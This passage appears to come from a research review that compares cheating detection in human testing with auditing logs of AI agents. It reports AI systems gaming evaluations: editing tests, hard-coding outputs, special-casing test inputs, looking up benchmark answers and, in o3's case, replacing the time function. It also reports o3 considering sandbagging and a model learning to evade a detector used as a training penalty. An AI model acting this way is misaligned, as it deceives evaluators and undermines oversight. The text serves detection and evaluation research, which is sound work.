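Suppose a pupil first got 15 items wrong and had a 5% chance of correcting each. We would expect 0.75 wrong-to-right changes, and the probability of six or more would be about one in 19,000. A simple count of changes ignores the number of initial errors, so it would treat a pupil who corrected six of 15 errors the same as one who made only six errors and corrected them all.

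Van der Linden and Jeon also examine the residuals, the differences between each observed change and its probability. These can reveal an odd pattern even if the total number of changes is ordinary, such as when a weak pupil corrects the hardest items and leaves the easy ones wrong. The model is meant to detect both pupils who compare answers and staff who alter them.

Kim finds it implausible that everyone reviews their answers, as the model assumes. Suppose only half of the pupils do, and these pupils have a 10% chance of correcting each error. The average over all pupils is then 5%, as in the example. But for an honest pupil who reviews everything, the probability of six or more corrections is about one in 440, so a test that used the average would flag such pupils over 40 times as often as it should. Van der Linden and Jeon did check how well their model works when pupils have limited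 opportunity to review. Later, in *Modeling Answer Change Behavior* (2017), they and De Boeck proposed a model that treats initial and final answers together and allows for more than one underlying trait.

### Which cheats change their answers

In *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, Ranger, Schmidt and Wolgast (2020) tested whether answer changes can reveal cheating by students themselves. They gave 733 students a 20-question mock exam in psychology and arranged for 66 of them to cheat. Some received eight of the questions and their answers the day before. Others received a note during the exam with either all the correct answers or an earlier student's answers.

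| Help received | Students | Average wrong-to-right changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 0.52 |
| Eight questions the day before, 2019 | 22 | 0.86 |
| Eight questions the day before, 2020 | 17 | 0.71 |
| All correct answers during the exam | 12 | 6.00 |
| An earlier student's answers during the exam | 15 | 2.33 |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, counting answer changes identified more than 80% of the students who received the full answer key. It was almost useless for identifying students with advance knowledge, because students who already know the answer have no reason to mark a different one first. Indicators based on response time worked better for those students, identifying about 60% in 2019 and 40% in 2020 at the same false alarm rate. The students who received another student's answers were hard to identify by any method.

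A decision tree that combined the indicators caught 28 of the 66 students who cheated and wrongly flagged 7 of the 667 honest students. The researchers built the tree from the same data, so it would probably do worse on a new exam. The groups were also small, and the students cheated because the researchers told them to or made it possible. Still, the difference between 6.00 and 0.86 changes is large, and it makes sense because an answer change can be a sign of help only if the student gets the help after first answering.

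### Revision within a chain of thought

Researchers say that a language model changes its answer in three different situations: when it replaces one candidate answer with another in the same chain of thought, when it switches answers after someone challenges it, and when it produces different answers on separate runs. Only the first resembles a test-taker revising their own answer, because the model's earlier answer is still in its context and nobody has given it new information.

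In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured such revisions in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 responses from each model. Another language model marked every place where a response reached a candidate answer. Human raters checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94% of them. The researchers then compared each candidate answer with the next one in the same response.

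In more than 90% of these comparisons, the model repeated its previous answer, right or wrong. Changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2% of the comparisons. Depending on the model, between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens came after the first candidate answer, and they raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The medical candidates also kept their answers about nine times in ten, and 3.7% of their revisits led to a change from wrong to right. But the figures for candidates and models count different things. If a model reaches an answer, corrects it and then confirms the correction nine times, only one of the ten comparisons shows a revision, even though the model changed its answer to that question. The share of responses that contain a revision can therefore be much higher than the share of comparisons that show one.

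Kang and colleagues found that models reached their first answer earlier on easier problems and then checked it more often, so repeated checking does not show that a model finds a problem hard. Training also affects how much a model checks. When the researchers trained two ordinary language models on worked solutions that contained six candidate answers instead of one, the models wrote longer responses and scored 4.05 percentage points higher. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3 points. A difference in the number of checks between two models may therefore reflect a difference in their training data.

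### Whether backtracking reflects doubt

A model can write "wait, let me reconsider" without being uncertain. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of uncertainty inside DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal calculations as it writes. They also forced the models to answer partway through, and had another language model judge from the text so far whether the first model had settled on an answer.

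On MMLU, where many questions require only recall, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, while the reader could identify the answer only later. In one response about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in one option was over 90% before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The contrast between easy and hard questions was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS-120B.

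The researchers also counted what they call inflection points, which include backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realisations. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, these made up 4.5% of the steps in less confident responses and 2.0% in the 215 of 522 responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Inflection points were therefore about twice as common when the model was less sure, but not rare when it was sure throughout. These figures support a weaker claim than the researchers' summary, which says that inflection points occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in internal confidence.

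Inflection points also do not reliably occur when confidence shifts. When answering MMLU questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often shortly after a shift as at other times. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS-120B the inflection points tended to come before the shift. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers counted as "shortly after". The connection is clear in some individual cases. For example, DeepSeek-R1 initially favoured the Python 2 answer to a question about Python 3 code, noticed the difference between the versions at step 38, and changed its answer as the probe's prediction changed. But an evaluator who has only the text cannot assume that every "wait" marks a shift in confidence.

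Doubt may also come from the model's own quick guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then compared these guesses with the answer after reasoning. On the three question sets in their main results, reasoning chains were 21% to 43% longer when the guesses were far from the reasoned answer than when they were close to it. In one example, a model guessed 2 for a counting question, correctly worked out 3, and then kept checking.

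Question difficulty does not seem to explain the longer chains, because the models needed about as much text to reach their first reasoned answer in both cases. The researchers also deleted the question from the prompt once one of the models had reached an answer, so that it could no longer trigger the same guess. This cut the text after the first answer by 31% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy. A model that keeps returning to an answer may therefore have solved the problem correctly and honestly.

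### Revision after a challenge

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, studied how models respond to advice. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the same latitude, the other latitude, or one they did not reveal. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. In half of the trials, they hid Gemma's first answer from it.

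Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible, Gemma switched only if the advice opposed it. A third of the visible-answer trials included opposing advice, so Gemma switched in about 39% of that third.

Switching after opposing advice can be reasonable. Suppose that a model is 80% confident in one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

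$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 63\%$$

It should keep its answer. If it had started at 60%, its confidence would fall to 39%, and it should switch. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with this standard and found that the model gave opposing advice too much weight relative to supporting advice.

If a model changes its answer when an evaluator asks "are you sure?", the evaluator can't conclude that the first answer was a guess, because the model may have known the answer and given in. A model that keeps its answer may simply be favouring it because it is visible in the conversation. The closest human parallel is a pupil who changes an answer because the teacher frowned at it, which is better evidence of the teacher's influence than of what the pupil knew.

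### Disagreement between separate runs

A model that answers the same question differently in two separate runs has not revised its answer, because neither run contains the other's answer. If a model picks one of two options 90% of the time and the other 10%, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Some of the switches that Kumaran and colleagues observed when the first answer was hidden came from this random variation.

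Agreement between runs doesn't show that the model knows the answer either. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, sampled 20 answers to each question and looked at questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers were more clustered than they would be if spread evenly over the options, and on many questions they were all identical. The clustering was stronger in larger models and in reasoning models. A model with a fixed misconception or a preference for one option can give the same wrong answer every time, whereas random guessing gives scattered answers.

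Shen and Yao also compared answers given without reasoning to answers from a separate run with full reasoning. The table shows how often wrong answers given without reasoning recurred in the run with reasoning.

| Question set | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 26% | 32% |
| DetectBench (reasoning from a given text) | 36% | 35% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 62% | 59% |

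Shen and Yao describe this as the persistence of an initial answer. But the model reasoned without access to its immediate answer, so that answer could not have influenced its reasoning. A misleading question or a falsehood learned in training could produce the same mistake in both runs. Some matches would also occur by chance, since two random wrong answers to a question with three options are the same half the time.

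### Interpreting an unchanged answer or a late switch

A model that gives one answer and never revises it may know the subject, remember that particular question or be guessing. Its chain of thought often doesn't show which, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote out an apparent search for answers that probes of the model had already found. Changing the numbers in the question can expose a remembered answer, as in the Zero-CoT Probe. To detect a guess, an evaluator can shuffle the options. A model that prefers option E regardless of content will still pick E, while one that knows the answer should choose it under its new letter.

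A late switch from wrong to right may be a genuine correction, like the one about Python 3, or an unexplained move to a leaked answer, like the one in the carrot problem that Wang and colleagues used to illustrate TRACE. The text between the two answers may help distinguish these cases. In a genuine correction, the text usually identifies a mistake, and the new answer follows from fixing it. A switch without such a fix is suspicious, although careless reasoning can also produce one. Kang and colleagues sorted revisions by whether the answers were right, so their figures do not show how many switches the text explained.

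Asking the model to judge its own change of answer is unlikely to help. Shen and Yao had Qwen3-8B choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and a different final answer, without telling it which was which. It chose the final answer at least 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer in 6.7% of cases on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR.

If the evaluator suspects a particular hint, replacing it with a wrong answer, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a clearer test. Without a known hint, an evaluator could follow the logic of erasure analysis and compare rates of late switches. Suppose a model switches late from wrong to right on 24 of 400 questions that may have leaked, and on 8 of 400 equally hard questions that are certainly new. If the questions are independent, the difference is 2.9 standard errors. But questions from one source often share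 a topic or a template, which would weaken the result. The comparison also suggests that about 8 of the 24 switches would have happened without a leak, but it cannot identify which ones.

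## Action logs of people and of AI agents

Answer changes are only a small part of what a computer can record. The log of a human test may also contain every page that a person opened and every message they moved, and an AI agent's log may contain thousands of commands and their results. A log can show cheating directly, for example when an agent opens a file of answers. A short response time or an early answer only suggests it. But to compare hundreds of logs, researchers first have to turn them into data.

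### Turning a human log into data

In Party Invitations, the email-sorting task from the OECD's survey of adult skills, people read replies to an invitation and drag each one into a folder for guests who can come or a folder for guests who cannot. Hwangbo and colleagues report that 1,340 people in the US sample took the task and 50.4% got full marks. The median log had 33 events, and the median time was 99 seconds.

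In *A Representation-Learning Item Response Model for Identifying Behaviorally Important Actions*, Park, Hwangbo and colleagues (2026) turn each raw log into an ordered list of actions with times. Each row of the raw log gives the person, the item, the time, the type of event and a description. They combine the event type and description into a label such as "drop message in Can Come folder". When a restart sets the clock back to zero, they add the time elapsed before the restart to all later times. They delete the markers that the software writes at the start and end of the task, and replace each run of keystrokes with one action that records the number of keys pressed.

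The labels need the right amount of detail. If they were just "drop message", someone who filed every reply correctly would have the same list of actions as someone who filed every reply in the wrong folder. If they included the exact position of the mouse, hardly any two people would share an action.

A simple way to compare the lists is to count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive actions. Suppose someone opens a message, drags it and drops it in Can Come, then opens the next one, drags it and drops it in Cannot Come. These six actions contain five neighbouring pairs, and the pair "open, drag" occurs twice. It never occurs in the list of someone who files messages without opening them.

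Some subsequences are so common that they distinguish nobody. Researchers therefore often give each count a weight that depends on how many people produced the subsequence. In a common version, known as TF-IDF, the weighted value is

$$c \times \ln\frac{N}{n}$$

where $c$ is how often the subsequence occurs in one person's log, $N$ is the number of people, and $n$ is the number whose logs contain it. With 1,340 people, a pair that everyone produced counts for nothing. A pair that 134 people produced has a weight of 2.3 per occurrence, and one that a single person produced has a weight of 7.2. A high value therefore means that the behaviour is unusual, which may be due to cheating, confusion or a slip of the mouse.

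Hwangbo and colleagues used n-grams to sort people into groups with similar behaviour. The groups were informative mainly among people who had answered wrongly. This limits the method's use for detecting cheating, where the main problem is separating right answers that people reached in different ways.

### Relating actions to success

Researchers can also look at which actions go with right answers, but a simple comparison can make an action look useful when it isn't. Suppose 100 strong test-takers succeed 80% of the time and 100 weak ones succeed 40% of the time, and opening every message doesn't change either rate. If 80 of the strong group and 40 of the weak group open every message, those who do so succeed 67% of the time and the others 50%, only because a larger share of those who open every message are strong.

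Park and colleagues deal with this by adding actions to the Rasch model. In outline, the log-odds that person $i$ gets item $j$ right are

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j + \sum_a w_{ja}\, z_{ija}$$

As before, $\theta_i$ is ability and $b_j$ is difficulty. The value $z_{ija}$ describes how the person performed action $a$, and the weight $w_{ja}$ describes how that action relates to success after accounting for ability and difficulty. A neural network calculates $z$ from the surrounding actions and their timing, because the same click may be exploration at the start of a task and a final check at the end.

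The data contain 2,025 combinations of action and item but only 1,996 people, so many weights could look important by chance. The model assumes that most weights are practically zero and estimates the probability that each one is not. Only a small set of actions passed this test, and the informative part of the log differed between items.

An action can have a large weight because it is part of the right answer, such as dropping a message in the right folder, so a large weight isn't necessarily a sign of strategy or effort. The model also doesn't detect cheating. To do that, researchers need examples of people who cheated, or at least a description of what cheating looks like in the software.

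### Gaming the system in tutoring software

Tutoring software gives pupils hints and immediate feedback, and some pupils exploit both. Ryan Baker and colleagues use the term "gaming the system" for trying to succeed by using properties of the software instead of learning the material. A pupil may click through the hints until the last one gives the answer, or enter one answer after another until the software accepts one. The log then shows several hint requests within seconds, or a burst of wrong answers on the same step.

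Baker and colleagues trained detectors on such logs, using classroom observers' records of how often each pupil gamed. These records came from outside the log, so the researchers did not have to assume that quick hint requests were gaming. In 2008 they reported that a detector for mathematics tutors transferred to new pupils and lessons. It also distinguished two types of gaming that were associated with different learning outcomes.

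The same clicks can have different causes. A pupil who asks for every hint may be avoiding the work, or may be stuck and want a worked example to study. Observers can sometimes tell which from what the pupil does next. Auditors of AI agents have the same problem, although an agent's log usually contains more text about what it was trying to do.

### What an agent's log contains

Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's log into three parts. The inputs are the task, the rules, the available tools and any hidden instructions from the model's developer. The execution is everything the agent wrote and did, plus the results of its tool calls. The outputs are the final submission and the grading, including what the grader received and how it reached its decision.

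An auditor who has only the commands may misjudge them. The same web search command can be normal work or a violation, depending on whether the task allows searching. Even where searching is allowed, looking up a formula differs from looking up the benchmark's answer file. An auditor therefore needs the complete instructions as well as the actions to classify a run as reward hacking.

Kirgis and colleagues collect exploits that several organisations found in agent logs. The table lists four kinds, each with an innocent action that could look similar.

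| Exploit | Example from agent logs | Similar but innocent action |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the answer | A web agent opens the benchmark's own dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data | A search leads to the dataset, and the agent leaves without using it |
| Reading future code history | A coding agent finds the later repair in the project's git history | The agent reads older history to understand the fault |
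| Hard-coding outputs | A program returns fixed answers instead of calculating them | The task itself specifies a fixed value |
| Altering the scorer | An agent changes the evaluation code to report success | The agent repairs a broken test that it is allowed to edit |

A search for suspicious commands would find many of these exploits, but also the innocent actions. Other exploits involve no obviously suspicious file. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a case from the research organisation METR in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the computer's time function to manipulate the scoring. An auditor who looked only for edited tests or opened answer files would have missed it.

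### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's audit

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs produced about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, far more than people could read. For four of the benchmarks, they had GPT-5 search 2,184 logs for specific behaviours. They described each behaviour in plain language and refined the description after reading examples. The description of cheating on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, covered leaked answers, forbidden tools and manipulation of the scoring.

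In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent came across the correct answer in the published dataset or in a research paper. But in two of the three examples the researchers describe, the agent carried on with the task without using the answer. The agent could therefore have copied the answer in all eight runs, but it may have gained a point from doing so in fewer of them.

The audit also found shortcuts on CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce published results by running the original code. One agent failed to run the code and guessed the results from what it knew about similar methods. Another, after repeated errors, wrote invented values into the program. A third needed the label on a graph's axis and searched the code for it instead of producing the graph. The last case is the hardest to classify because the label was probably right, but the agent had not shown that it could reproduce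 the graph.

To test the automated reader, Kapoor and colleagues checked some of its flags by hand:

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Flags checked | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Breaking an instruction | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench | Verifying a result | 31 | 100% |
| TAU-bench (airline customer service) | Breaking an instruction | 36 | 94% |

These results are good, but none of them concerns the cheating descriptions. The check also measured precision but not recall, which would have required reading long, unflagged logs for missed cases. The real number of runs in which agents found answers could therefore be higher or lower than eight.

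The official TAU-bench software included a file of worked examples to show the agent before each task, and the log analysis also revealed that some of them came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discarded all results from that version of the agent, which had cost about $1,000 to produce. The scores alone would not have exposed the fault, because an agent that has seen test items simply looks more capable.

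Logs can also help explain low scores. On AssistantBench, 56% of failed runs hit an obstacle such as a crashed browser, compared with 2% of successful ones. Some of those failures may be due more to the test equipment than to the model. However, the researchers point out that removing an obstacle might only have exposed the agent's next mistake.

In the audit, AssistantBench agents that checked their result against a second source succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 55% for the others. As with the human logs, this difference could arise because better models check more often. Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistical models that account for differences between AI models and between tasks, and warn against causal claims without an experiment.

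### Tasks that cannot be passed honestly

In an ordinary benchmark, someone has to decide whether each suspicious run was cheating. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by creating programming tasks with no honest way to pass. They took short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and real faults in large software projects from SWE-bench, then had a language model change the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions.

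Each task has two altered versions. In the one-off version, one test expects a wrong result. For example, the instructions ask for a count of certain integers between 10 and 20, and the correct count is 2, but the changed test expects 3. In the conflicting version, a new test contradicts an existing one, for example by requiring a function to return 5 for an input where the existing test requires 4.

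The researchers prompted agents to follow the instructions rather than the tests, not to edit the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong. An agent that passed must therefore have broken the instructions. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded tasks that the original repair or an unchanged program could still pass, which were 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

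GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, o3 passed 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The gap between the two benchmarks could be due to the size of the projects or to the extra tools the agents had on SWE-bench.

The agents in the logs cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests. Others returned an object that counts as equal to anything, recognised the test inputs and treated them specially, or counted how often the test called a function and changed the answer based on the count. The last method can satisfy two tests that contradict each other.

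Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods in more than 14% of their cheating runs, so test edits made up at most 58% of those runs. A detector that looked only for edited tests would miss a much larger share of the OpenAI models' cheating, and could make them look more honest than the other models.

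The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one. The strictest prompt reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, letting agents hand a faulty task to a human reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A cheating rate therefore describes how a model behaves under particular instructions and shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait.

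Subtracting the cheating rate on impossible tasks from an ordinary benchmark score would not reliably correct the score for cheating, because a model that cheats on 54% of impossible tasks may cheat rarely when it can solve the problem honestly. The rate also leaves out failed attempts to cheat, because Zhong and colleagues counted only runs that passed.

### The case for reading logs, and the objections

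Kirgis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that credible evaluation of agents requires log analysis. People use benchmark scores to conclude that an agent is capable, will be useful in practice, and is safe to deploy. Each conclusion can be wrong without any change in the score. Two agents that fail a coding task both score zero, even if one made a typing error and the other deleted part of the project.

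Deliberate underperformance is one of their clearest examples. Besides the physics case, in which o3 proposed to answer wrongly, they describe a log in which o3 considered doing badly on a capability test but then answered honestly. Considering this did not change o3's score, so it could be detected only from the log.

A model's written plan to answer wrongly is good evidence of sandbagging if the model then gives a wrong answer to a question it can normally solve. If it answers honestly instead, the plan shows only that it considered sandbagging. The absence of a plan proves little, since Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that models can exploit a loophole without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

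Reading logs complements building better benchmarks. Evaluators can prevent some cheating by removing future git history and hiding the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered performance on the original tasks. Evaluators can only close loopholes that they know about, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut in a long task. By reading logs, evaluators can find loopholes to close in the next version of the benchmark.

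Others argue that results are what matter, and that an agent that finds an unexpected shortcut has shown a useful skill. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict performance elsewhere. An agent that copies a bug fix from the code's later history will have nothing to copy when it meets a new bug. They also looked at airline tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their reliability scores were similar. The argument for accepting shortcuts is more convincing when the shortcut will also be available in real use. For example, a customer who only wants a fact has no reason to complain if the agent finds it on a public page.

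The most practical objection is that people cannot read millions of tokens, so another language model has to do it and will make mistakes. Evaluators then have to pay both for that model and for checking its accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and they expect it to cost less than running the agent again. So far, whether these models are accurate enough depends on the kind of exploit and on what the model has for comparison.

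### Language models as readers of logs

Zhong and colleagues could measure recall without disputed labels, because every passing run on an impossible task was a violation. Language models that read the runs caught 86–89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve larger projects. Larger projects give an agent more places to hide an exploit and more plausible explanations for it. These detection rates do not account for false alarms, which matter more when cheating is rare.

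Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested readers on a wider range of exploits. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 trajectories (complete records of an agent's conversation and actions), of which 249 are benign. It is unrelated to the TRACE score, which measures how early a model can earn its reward.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, and three software engineers checked them, accepting about 81%. The benign ones are designed to resemble hacks, so that a reader cannot rely on obvious signs. The trajectories are synthetic, however, and real agents may cheat in other ways.

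The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when given one trajectory at a time and 63% when given several together. This suggests that an exploit is easier to detect alongside examples of normal work. For instance, an unusually long time limit may look reasonable until it is compared with trajectories in which other agents made the program faster instead.

The detection rate is a macro F1, the average of the F1 for hacked trajectories and the F1 for benign ones, not the share of hacks that the reader caught. With equal numbers of each, random guessing would score about 50%, and a reader that never flagged anything would score 33%. The 45% is therefore a poor result, and even a reader that scores 63% makes many errors. When Claude Opus 4.5 read trajectories one at a time, it flagged no benign ones but missed most of the hacks, despite being good at programming.

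Readers were best at recognising test tampering, which often leaves a visible change in the code. They did much worse with leaked information and misuse of tools, where the same action can be legitimate in another context. They also tended to judge that an agent had done nothing wrong if the user in the conversation had accepted its work. An auditor can reduce that problem by giving the reader the original task and asking whether the work meets it, regardless of what the user said.

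### Simple flags, text features and internal probes

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of detector on the same runs. The team collected 173,561 short coding runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with up to three attempts per run. The model could edit the tests in some runs and only read them in others. A run counted as a shortcut if the final files showed altered tests, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the test inputs or another way around the evaluation. GPT-5.4 supplied most of the labels, and a second model agreed with it on 95.9% of an earlier set.

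Their main measure is the within-problem ROC AUC, which compares shortcut runs with honest runs on the same problem. An ordinary AUC pools runs from all problems, so a detector can do well just by recognising problems on which models often cheat. Suppose 80 of 100 runs on a hard problem are shortcuts, compared with 20 of 100 on an easy one. A detector that gives every run on the hard problem one high score and every run on the easy problem one low score has an ordinary AUC of 0.80, even though it cannot distinguish shortcuts from honest runs within either problem.

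The within-problem version makes only comparisons of that kind. Let $\text{AUC}_p$ be the AUC for the runs on problem $p$ alone. The measure is the average over the $P$ problems that have both kinds of run:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\text{AUC}_p$$

The detector in the example scores 0.5 because all its comparisons within a problem are ties. In the study, 239 of the 315 test problems had both kinds of run.

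| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model edited the tests | 0.772 | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| The run passed and the model edited the tests | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Untrained language model reads the run | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Frequencies of words and word pairs | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| 22 features of the code and tests | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
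| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Probes and code features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Checking for edited tests works well, but only when the model can edit them. It still causes some false alarms, because a model can reformat a test or add a valid case without making the test easier.

Requiring that the run also pass would exclude most shortcut runs, because most of them failed. In the editable version, only 333 of the 2,478 shortcut runs passed the visible tests while failing a hidden set that checked the program properly. An evaluator can use those 333 to measure how much cheating raised the score, but needs all 2,478 to measure how often the model tries to cheat.

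This choice also affects training. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors only on successful exploits in all the runs, the detectors' AUC for finding attempts in the editable version was between 0.133 and 0.650. An AUC below 0.5 means a detector usually ranked an attempted shortcut as less suspicious than honest work. Training the same detectors on all attempts raised the range to 0.946–0.998.

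The word-frequency detector weights the words in the code with TF-IDF, the same method used for the n-grams from human logs. It scored well in the first tests, partly because it was trained on thousands of labelled shortcuts. But words are easy to change, and when the researchers used the detector to penalise Qwen3-8B during further training, the model learned to take shortcuts with few comments in the code. By step 240, the detector's AUC on passing runs had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and 46% of the passing solutions were again shortcuts.

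The probe reads two of the model's layers as it writes each token. It gives every token a suspicion score and averages the eight highest, so the rest of a long program doesn't dilute the score of a short piece of suspicious code. It needs no further text from the model and can score a program before it is finished. When the researchers used probes of this kind as a strong penalty, shortcuts fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. A penalty based on the 22 code features also resisted evasion for 240 steps, so access to the model's internal states isn't always necessary.

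These near-perfect figures call for some caution because most of the prompts told the model to pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version explicitly allowed it to print the expected outputs. Without that permission, the share of shortcuts in the read-only version fell from 22% to 0.9%, or 37 of 4,000 runs. Using a cut-off from the main experiment, the probe in the table caught about 27 of the 37 and wrongly flagged about four honest runs. Its precision was nearly 90% despite the low base rate, but that figure is based on very few shortcuts. When the model could edit the tests, removing "by any means necessary" did not reduce cheating.

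The probe's result cannot be compared directly with the readers' 63% on the benchmark of 517 trajectories, because the two studies used different measures. The probe also learned from about 133,000 labelled runs by the same model on the same type of problem, whereas the readers had no such training and faced long conversations on many subjects. In Jiang and colleagues' own data, an untrained reader reached only 0.672 when the tests were editable. An outside evaluator testing a new commercial model is usually closer to the reader's position, with neither the labelled runs nor access to the model's internal states.

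### Scoring the runs that contain cheating

Evaluators who find cheating must still decide how to score it. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

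An invented example shows how the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, cheats successfully on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the agent succeeds 30% of the time, and its time horizon is shorter than these tasks. If the evaluator leaves out the cheating runs, the agent succeeds on three of six, or 50%, and its time horizon equals the length of these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the agent succeeds 70% of the time, and its time horizon is longer than these tasks.

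Testers face the same choice with rapid guesses, which they can mark wrong, leave out or score as is. Marking a cheating run as a failure is right if the agent could not have done the task honestly, but it understates the ability of an agent that could have done the work and found a quicker way. Leaving the run out is fair only if the agent was as likely to cheat on tasks it could solve as on those it could not. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining tasks are the easier ones, and the estimate of its ability will be too high.

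If the log shows that an agent tried several legitimate approaches, failed, and then edited the scorer, the agent was probably stuck. An agent that looked for the answer file at once has shown little about its ability. Closing the loophole and rerunning the same tasks would give more direct evidence.
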